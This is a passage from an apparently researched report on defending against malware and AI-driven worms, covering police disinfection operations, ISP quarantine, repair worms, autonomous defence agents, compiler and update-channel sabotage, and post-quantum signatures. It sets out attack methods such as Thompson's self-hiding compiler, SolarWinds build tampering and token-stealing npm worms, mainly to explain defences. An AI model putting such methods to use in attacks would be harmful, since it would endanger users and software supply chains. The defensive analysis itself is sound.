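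### Cleaning other people's devices

Police have removed malware from private devices without asking the owners first. In the United States, they need a warrant to do this. The table shows the best-documented operations.

| Operation | Scale | What investigators did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2021 | About 1.6 million infected computers identified worldwide | Cut computers off, then uninstalled Emotet | Other malware that Emotet had installed |
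| KV botnet, December 2023 | Hundreds of US routers | Deleted the malware and blocked its controllers | Flaws in routers past their end of support |
| PlugX, 2024–2025 | About 4,258 US computers | Triggered the malware's own delete command | Copies on USB sticks |
| Hijacked TP-Link routers, 2026 | Routers in more than 23 US states | Reset settings and closed the attackers' way in | Outdated firmware |
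| Gootloader, November 2026 | More than 100 servers | Removed the malware | Infections on other computers |

Emotet was malware that criminals used to install other malware, including ransomware. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that police outside the United States gained access to Emotet's servers in January 2021 and replaced the malware on them with their own file. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine Emotet update, and it cut them off from the criminals. In April the same file uninstalled Emotet. Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021) reports that the file removed Emotet from all infected devices, but it can only have reached computers that had contacted the captured servers. In November 2021 criminals began to rebuild Emotet with the help of another botnet, so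 the operation interrupted it for about ten months.

The KV operators fought back much sooner, and began trying to recapture devices on 8 December 2023, two days after a judge signed the first warrant. Black Lotus Labs saw them contact 3,045 devices by 11 December. They contacted 630 of these (21%) on more than one day that month. The researchers call this a reinfection rate, although a connection does not prove that the device was infected again. By the end of January they considered the main part of the botnet dead, and credited both the FBI's cleaning and Lumen's blocking.

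A restart can undo such a repair. The KV malware existed only in memory, so restarting a router removed it. But the US Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* warns that a restart also removes the FBI's protections and leaves the router open to the same attack. Most of these routers no longer received patches, so the FBI urged owners to replace them.

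PlugX was spying software, and one version spread on USB sticks. In 2023, the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over the address of an abandoned PlugX control server. It found that the malware had a built-in command to delete itself. French police and the FBI sent this command to infected computers. The FBI needed nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and finished in January 2025. The command did not clean USB sticks, so plugging in an infected one could bring the malware back.

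The 2026 operations were similar. In April the FBI sent commands to TP-Link routers that Russian military intelligence had configured to redirect web traffic through its own servers. The commands restored normal settings, and owners could reverse every change, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*. In June police disinfected nearly 15,000 hacked websites that spread SocGholish malware, according to The Record's *Police raid malware network tied to Russia's Evil Corp hacker group*. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The 100 servers described in the US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) were a small part of the damage, but criminals had used the botnet to infect other machines.

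Investigators can clean an infected device only if they understand the malware and have a way into the device. The malware often provides one. In January 2024 the FBI used the Moobot malware on hijacked routers to delete files that Russian hackers had stored there, according to the US Department of Justice. The FBI first tested its commands on the affected router models. Such testing is feasible for a handful of models but would take far longer for hundreds. Investigators can clean large numbers of devices if the devices share a control system. The US Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* describes one such botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices, whose operators tried to stop the FBI and failed.

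### Disconnection and replacement

An internet provider can quarantine an infected customer by limiting their connection to a page of cleaning instructions. Orçun Çetin and colleagues tested this with a Dutch provider in a trial published in 2019. The customers' devices were infected with Mirai, malware that had taken over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers in 2016 through factory-set passwords. Among quarantined customers, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days. Customers who only got an email did no better than those who were not notified.

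If infections disappear at a steady rate, removing 92% of them in 14 days means an average cleaning time of about 5.5 days. In the growth equation, a worm that doubled every day would then die out if no more than 26% of devices were unpatchable, compared with 14% when cleaning takes ten days. But some of these infections would probably have disappeared without quarantine, because a restart removes Mirai, and 58% to 74% of infections disappeared even where nobody warned the owners. Quarantine would probably work more slowly against malware that survives a restart. Quarantine also cuts off other services that use the connection, such as a phone line or a medical alarm, so quarantining an uninfected device by mistake can cause harm.

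Replacing a device is the last resort. It removes malware in the firmware and is the only way to fix a flaw in the chip, but it is slow because someone has to make, deliver and install each new device. Within a 72-hour period in October 2023, an attack permanently disabled more than 600,000 routers belonging to customers of one US internet provider, which had to send out new ones. Few providers keep that many in stock, and an outbreak that affected several of them at once would leave them competing for the same supply.

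### Worms that repair other machines

Because worms spread faster than owners install patches, some programmers have tried using worms to spread the repair. The Blaster worm began infecting Windows computers on 11 August 2003. A week later, a second worm, Welchia, got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Its author programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

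Welchia did so much damage that many victims considered it worse than Blaster. Before each attack, it sent a short test message to check whether a computer existed at the address, and the messages from thousands of copies overwhelmed whole networks. The worm disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Any repair worm of this design has the same problem, because it has to search as widely as the worm it targets, every repaired computer joins the search, and no copy has a way to detect when the work is finished.

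Hajime, a gentler program that appeared in 2016, entered simple devices through factory-set passwords, as Mirai did, and then blocked the connections that Mirai used. It displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be "just a white hat", meaning a well-intentioned hacker. The security company Kaspersky counted about 300,000 infected devices in 2017. Hajime also ran only in memory, so a restart removed it and its protection, and the old password worked again. Its unknown author could also have sent an attack program to all of those devices at any time.

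In 2017, the malware BrickerBot destroyed vulnerable devices so that Mirai could not use them. It logged in with factory-set passwords and overwrote the devices' storage. Its creator claimed to have destroyed more than 10 million devices, but nobody has confirmed that figure. This method reduces the number of devices a botnet can recruit, but it harms their owners just as a destructive worm would. That is hard to defend for a camera, and indefensible for a device that controls heating or medical equipment.

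*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes a scenario in which criminals train a model on old exploits and use it to produce a steady supply of malware against phones and IoT devices that rarely get updates. Well-meaning people respond with "vaccine" malware, but it is faulty and millions of devices stop working. The scenario is not a forecast, but Welchia and BrickerBot had already done similar things on a smaller scale. AI would make it easier for amateurs to write such a vaccine quickly, but testing it on thousands of device types would remain just as hard.

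### Malware with no operator to cut off

Once a worm like the one in Toronto was spreading, neither seizing control servers nor arresting its author would stop it, because each copy selects its own targets. The method that worked on Sality might cut some copies off from one another, since they share stolen passwords and send queries to models on other machines. But Sality was vulnerable because it never verified the identity of the machines it communicated with, and the author of a new worm could require a digital signature on every message.

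With no fixed control address to block, providers could look for infected machines with GPUs. Many weaker devices may rely on a model running on one such machine, and disconnecting it would stall them until they found another. This would work only while models need powerful hardware.

Remote cleaning would be much harder than it was for Emotet or PlugX, because an AI-driven worm might not have an update system that police can take over or a command to delete itself. Investigators would then have to get into infected devices some other way, perhaps through the flaw the worm used. But the worm might have used different flaws on different devices, or patched the flaw after getting in.

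Emergency updates, disconnection and replacement work whether or not the malware has an operator. Only disconnection, however, is both fast and available for devices that no longer get patches. Plans for a serious AI-driven worm should therefore prioritise quarantine by internet providers, even though police operations have so far focused on control servers.

### Defence agents and the UK's Cyber Shield

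Defenders could also respond faster by letting software choose the response. In 2018, a NATO research group that included Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory published a design for this, the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA). It is meant for military equipment, such as a vehicle or drone, that may lose contact with human specialists while under attack. The agent monitors the machine it runs on, works out what is happening, compares possible responses and carries one out. It can communicate with other agents and learn from the results. It must also stay hidden from malware, which would try to disable it first.

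The AICA design lets an agent delete or isolate software, even at some risk to the machine, but only on the agent's own computer and under rules set in advance. The agent therefore avoids Welchia's mistake of entering other machines to repair them.

AICA has led to research prototypes, but by late 2026 there was no public sign that any armed force had put a complete agent into service. Companies use simpler automation. Since 2023, for example, Microsoft's security software has been able to isolate a computer or suspend an account automatically when it detects an attack with high confidence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. One reason is that a failed attack does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender's mistake can shut down a hospital.

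The NCSC nevertheless wants to build such agents for the whole country. Its *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a programme for "agentic detection, analysis and response". Each organisation would control "red" agents that look for weaknesses in its systems and "blue" agents that defend them. Agents in different organisations would warn one another about attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (2026), the system would also scan important British networks for exposed flaws and automatically block known malicious domains and networks nationwide.

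Most of this is still a plan. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that some of the scanning exists, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC has given no timeline. The government has since assigned the project £60 million, including £25 million that British companies can compete for. Another £70 million will pay for a centre that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. Stan (2026) notes in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the announcement does not specify how far the tools may act without human oversight.

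British security specialists welcomed the idea but doubted that it would address the most common problems. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the security tester Michael Jepson points out that attackers often break into organisations through weak passwords and bad configuration. Kevin Marriott, of the training company Immersive, asks who would act on everything the scanners find. His question is fair, because many of the flaws Anthropic has reported are still unpatched.

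The warnings between organisations would probably be the most useful part against an AI-driven worm, because they could get machines isolated within minutes. Blocking known domains would do little if the worm didn't use any. The first tests will cover government and critical industries, and the published plans do not include cleaning home routers and cameras.

### Who may enter a private device

In most countries it is a crime to enter someone's computer without permission, even to repair it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, makes no general exception for good intentions. Police therefore need specific legal authority. Since December 2016, US rules have allowed one judge to approve remote access to hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Before that, investigators might have needed a warrant from each district. Such a warrant does not cover devices abroad. Sekoia offered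 its PlugX cleaning method to other countries, but police used it in only ten.

Standing authority would let an agency act in an emergency without a new court order each time. Its supporters argue that speed matters, because a worm that doubled every day would grow 128-fold during a week of legal preparation. They also note that owners often don't know their device is infected, and that the victims of its attacks never agreed to be harmed. CrowdStrike similarly praises disruptions that do not require "years of judicial process". But the Glassworm operation is weak support for entering private devices, because it cut communication channels and left the malware for owners to remove.

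Opponents worry that an agency able to delete malware from a million routers could also install surveillance software on them, or disable them all with a faulty command. They also worry that other governments might claim the right to alter devices outside their borders. The FBI's record is reassuring so far. In both router operations, it tested its commands, collected no user content and arranged for owners to be told. But the operations covered only a few router models, a judge supervised them, and the FBI had time to prepare.

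The warrants also do not seem to have been the main delay. Investigators had to understand the malware, find the infected devices and test the commands, and a standing power would not shorten any of that work. Preparation would help more. An agency could test cleaning tools for the most common routers in advance and keep a judge on call.

Japan has gone further than most democracies in letting the state access or disable private devices. Since 2019 a government research institute has been legally allowed to try common passwords on Japanese devices, so that internet providers can warn the owners of any it gets into. A law passed in 2025 will let the police and armed forces disable computers used in serious attacks, normally after an independent commission approves. Other countries could more easily justify a similar power if it covered only deleting identified malware and adding blocks that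 the owner can reverse. Patching is riskier because it changes how the device works. Disabling a device should require the owner's consent or a court order, unless the device directly threatens lives.

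## Protecting the countermeasures from sabotage

Attackers can capture the channels that deliver emergency updates and cleaning programs. NotPetya began this way in 2017, when attackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program used across Ukraine, and sent the worm to its customers as a routine update. Malware sent through a captured channel can infect every device the channel serves, and it can spread faster than an ordinary worm because it does not have to search for victims.

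An attacker who is already inside the developers' computers is harder to stop. They could alter a patch before anyone signs it, and devices would then install the malware because its signature is genuine. Defenders therefore have to protect the computers used to write, compile and sign a fix as well as the servers that deliver it.

### Wittkotter's threat levels

Wittkotter expects the owner of a Hacker-AI to sabotage any defence against it. He sorts the possible situations into levels that determine how careful the developers have to be.

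| Level | Situation |
|---|---|
| TL-0 | Developers take few or no special precautions |
| TL-1 | Nobody has evidence of a Hacker-AI, but developers act as if one were trying to interfere |
| TL-2 | Developers have evidence that one is attacking their work |
| TL-2X | Its operators also threaten or attack the people involved |
| TL-3 | A country has used one to attack another country |
| TL-4 | The defenders have lost |

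He recommends assuming TL-1 from the start, because its precautions hardly affect anyone outside the project. Some teams could begin with ordinary security while others harden the tools and later recheck the early work.

One of his suggested signs of TL-2, many attacks that each use a different zero-day, is now much less useful. Zero-days were expensive when people had to find them by hand, but Claude models have since found tens of thousands of candidate flaws in open-source software, so a wave of zero-days could now come from ordinary criminals with a good model.

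The plan assumes that developers won't notice sabotage when it happens, and relies on finding it later and repairing the damage quickly. All source code would be public, with a named person responsible for each change. An attacker would then have to hide malicious code in the compiled program, which people cannot easily read. Different developers would compile the same source code on different systems and compare the results. They would also store the compiled files on discs that nobody can alter, and log the hash of every program that ran on their machines.

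Simple checking devices, even ones built years later, could examine these records. If the altered program goes onto the disc, the evidence stays there permanently. If a clean copy does, it will not match the programs on people's devices. Once investigators found tampering, they would repair the tool responsible, recompile the affected programs and send out replacements automatically.

Developers would write code on one computer and compile it on another. Neither computer would have wireless hardware, a working network socket, a microphone or a camera. If the threat rose, the developers would hand over their work in person, and they and their families would receive protection. Isolation makes sabotage harder but not impossible, since Stuxnet used USB sticks to reach computers that had no internet connection.

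Wittkotter writes that he would be "very surprised" if defenders who started at TL-3 could protect their work. The machines that manufacture security hardware also run on software, and sabotage might not show until a factory started using them. He thinks it would probably be impossible to free a country already under a Hacker-AI's surveillance.

Comparing compiled files also has a weakness. If the same malware controls every developer's compiler, the files could all match and all be infected.

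### Compilers that hide their own changes

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described this problem in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, and developers usually compile each new version with the previous one. Thompson's attack takes advantage of this:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
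2. The attacker makes a further change, so that the compiler adds both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. The attacker compiles the altered compiler once and then restores the original source code.

The source code is now clean, but every later version of the compiler still contains both changes. Attackers used a simpler version of the idea in 2015. They distributed an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, which added malicious code to thousands of iPhone apps without their developers' knowledge. Apple approved and signed the apps as usual.

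In 2005, David A. Wheeler published diverse double-compiling, a test for sabotaged compilers. To test a suspect compiler, A, defenders need its source code and an unrelated compiler, T.

1. They compile A's source code with T. The result, X, should behave like a clean copy of A, although its bytes differ because T generates instructions differently.
2. They compile A's source code again, this time with X, to get Y.
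3. They compile A's source code with A itself and compare the result with Y.

The two files are identical if A is clean, because X and A do the same work on the same input, but they differ if A contains Thompson's changes. T doesn't have to be completely trustworthy, as long as it has no hidden code that reacts to A's source code. Wheeler later used the test on GCC, the compiler used to build much of Linux, with an Intel compiler as T.

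Malware that controlled both compilers, or the program that compares the files, could still fake a match. Defenders could use an old computer that has never been online, or start from a program small enough to check by hand. Since 2023, Guix, a version of Linux, has been able to build its software from a starting program of 357 bytes. That process still needs a working processor and kernel, so people have less to take on trust but still have to trust those two.

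All these comparisons require a compiler to produce the same bytes every time. Many programs compile differently each time because the compiled file includes the date, the name of a folder or a list in random order. Removing such differences makes a build reproducible. Anyone can then compile the public source code and check that the result has the same hash as the maker's program. Debian, a large Linux distribution, has achieved this for well over 90% of its packages. Reproducible builds are much rarer in device firmware, which often contains secret code from chip suppliers. A maker could still let an independent auditor do the check under a confidentiality agreement.

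### Several signers and a public record

The Update Framework (TUF), which Justin Samuel and colleagues published in 2010, is a design for update systems that can survive the theft of some signing keys. It divides the signing into four roles:

- Root keys, which stay offline, determine which keys are valid for every role.
- Targets keys sign the hash and size of each update file.
- Snapshot keys sign a list of current version numbers, so that an attacker cannot combine old and new parts.
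- Timestamp keys frequently sign a short notice of the latest snapshot, which soon expires.

A device stores the version numbers it has seen and refuses anything older, much as the counter in a root of trust blocks older firmware. If an attacker instead blocked all new updates, the last notice would expire and the device could warn its owner.

The most important roles can require several signatures. Suppose five people hold root keys, any three of them can sign, and each key has a 5% chance of being stolen. The chance that an attacker gets at least three is

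10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%,

compared with 5% for a single key. The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent. If all five people keep their keys on the same model of laptop, one exploit might be enough to steal them all, so they should use different hardware. The arrangement also lets the other three replace two lost keys.

Requiring several signatures does not help if the signers are deceived, or if a government orders them to approve a special version for one target. A public log makes such versions harder to hide. The maker adds the hash of every release to a list that anyone can read, and devices refuse updates that are not on it. The log combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash covers the whole list. A device needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, to check that a release is in a list of a billion.

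Such a log serves the same purpose as Wittkotter's discs, and makers can introduce it with existing hardware. Google keeps one for the system software on its Pixel phones, although owners have to do the check themselves. A log does not stop an infected release that the maker has added to it, so someone still has to examine the releases.

### Four failures

SolarWinds, an American company, makes software for managing computer networks. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers put malware on the server that compiled this software. The malware waited until compilation began, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Nobody discovered the backdoor for about nine months. A signature check could not have caught it, and if the release had needed several signers, they would probably have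 approved it too. Compiling the source code on a separate, clean system and comparing the results would have revealed the tampering. SolarWinds has since begun compiling its software in parallel in separate environments.

The attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, targeted its maintainer. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan gained the right to publish releases and in early 2024 added a backdoor that would have let its author run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but hardly any ordinary servers.

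Recompiling the XZ release would not have exposed the backdoor, because it was in the files that everyone compiled. But the script that activated it appeared only in the release files, not in the project's public code repository, so comparing the two would have revealed it. A more careful attacker could have put the script in the repository too, and then only a thorough review by a second person, or perhaps by an AI model, could have caught it.

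Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, spread through software updates. It infected packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access tokens, and used any npm token it found to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages. It infected more than 500 packages, and a second wave in November infected hundreds more. If npm had required approval from a second person or a physical security key, a stolen token would not have been enough to publish anything. npm has since shortened the life of these tokens.

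Users can also protect themselves by waiting a few days before installing new versions, since researchers often find infected packages quickly. However, this also delays real patches: by the growth equation, a one-day wait during an outbreak increases infections by about 15% if they double every five days, and by 100% if they double daily.

Attackers broke into a regional update server for the antivirus program eScan and placed a malicious file there, according to *How a Compromised eScan Update Enabled Multi‑Stage Malware and Blockchain C2* (Ng, 2026). Customers who downloaded the update during a two-hour period on 20 January 2026 were affected. The malware then changed Windows and eScan settings to block later updates that could have removed it. Those computers needed another way to receive the repair, so makers should have a way to deliver repairs that doesn't depend on the usual update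 channel.

Ng does not say whether the file carried a valid signature. If it did not, devices that checked every file against keys stored away from the server would have refused it. If the attackers had obtained a valid signature, TUF's requirement for several signers would have been the better protection.

### Signatures that have to last as long as the device

All of these techniques assume that an attacker cannot forge a signature. Most update signatures use RSA or elliptic curves. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both by working out the private key from the public one, though no such computer exists yet. Post-quantum cryptography replaces RSA and elliptic curves with methods that should withstand such an attack.

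Long device lifetimes make quantum-resistant signatures more urgent than many people assume. Many put encryption first because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, whereas a forged signature is useful only while devices still accept it. However, an industrial controller bought today may still be running in 2041, and if its root of trust holds the hash of an RSA key, no update can change that. The NSA (2026) warns that such devices may need costly hardware replacement, and advises buyers to prioritise quantum-resistant firmware signatures and roots of trust.

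Makers can choose between two main types of replacement. ML-DSA, a NIST standard, relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Hash-based signatures rely only on the strength of a hash function, and *wolfCOSE Adds Post-Quantum LMS Signatures* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes them as attractive for firmware for that reason.

The simplest hash-based method signs a single bit. The signer picks two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hash of each. To sign a 1, the signer reveals the secret for 1, and anyone can check it against the published hash. Signing a 256-bit hash takes a set of 256 pairs. Each set is safe to use only once, so the signer prepares many sets and combines their hashes into one public key, as a public log does with its entries. A maker that releases an update every month for 15 years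 needs only 180 sets. It must keep a reliable record of which sets it has used, because an attacker could combine two signatures from the same set to forge another.

Ivezic (2026) reports in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* that MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found these signatures were slower to reach products than post-quantum methods for exchanging encryption keys, which were already shipping. A family of reprogrammable chips from Altera is among the first to use the signatures, checking its startup software with ML-DSA, according to *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs* (Ivezic, 2026).

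Testing adds another delay, because many regulated organisations can use only cryptographic products that have passed an official validation. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found that only 23 of 854 validation records covered either of NIST's two main post-quantum standards. Only six of these were for hardware security modules, the devices in which companies often keep signing keys. The encryption library OpenSSL added both standards in April 2025, but validation took another 19 months.

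US rules are pushing buyers to move faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a deadline of 1 January 2027 for national security systems. Other government systems of high importance have until 2031 to change their signatures. Neither rule covers household devices, so a few more years of delay could add billions of long-lived devices with old keys. The cheapest devices check no signatures, so the choice of algorithm makes no difference to their security.

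### Weaknesses found with AI

AI may weaken signatures before quantum computers do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature method NIST was considering as a future standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. No product used HAWK, so the discovery did no harm, and it came early enough to influence the choice of standard.

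In November, Anthropic published a more worrying result, a quantum attack on the type of lattice on which ML-DSA relies. The attack becomes much faster than earlier ones as one measure of the lattice's size grows. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack does not threaten ML-DSA at its actual size, where it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The group expects improvements to the attack, but nobody yet knows whether they will make real systems easier to break.

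*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises organisations that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a hurried change could introduce mistakes. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, since a quantum computer could break the older ones with far less work. NIST (2026) has said it remains confident in its standards.

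In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had independently discovered flaws in some cryptographic methods on which the internet relies. The flaws are in the mathematics, so patching the software that implements these methods would not fix them. The companies say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. They have not named the algorithms or published how they found the flaws, so outsiders cannot tell whether update signatures are affected.

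*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies also see no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA has told operators of national security systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software, but has not described them as broken. For systems that cannot change yet, it suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. The companies appear to take the problem seriously. They had expected to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

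Device makers should replace their signing keys before anyone can forge their signatures. They can send existing devices a new key in an update signed with the old one, but once an attacker can forge the old signature, a device cannot distinguish the maker's update from the attacker's. The update must also make the device reject the old key, which is impossible if the chip's permanent startup code depends on that key. Microsoft took more than two years to replace the Secure Boot certificates, even though nobody was attacking them.

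New devices can require two signatures on each update, based on different mathematics, such as ML-DSA and a hash-based method. CIRG encourages such combinations. An attacker would have to break both methods, and the second signature would add only a few kilobytes. If one method weakened, the maker could replace it while the other still protected the device, provided the chip had room for a new key.
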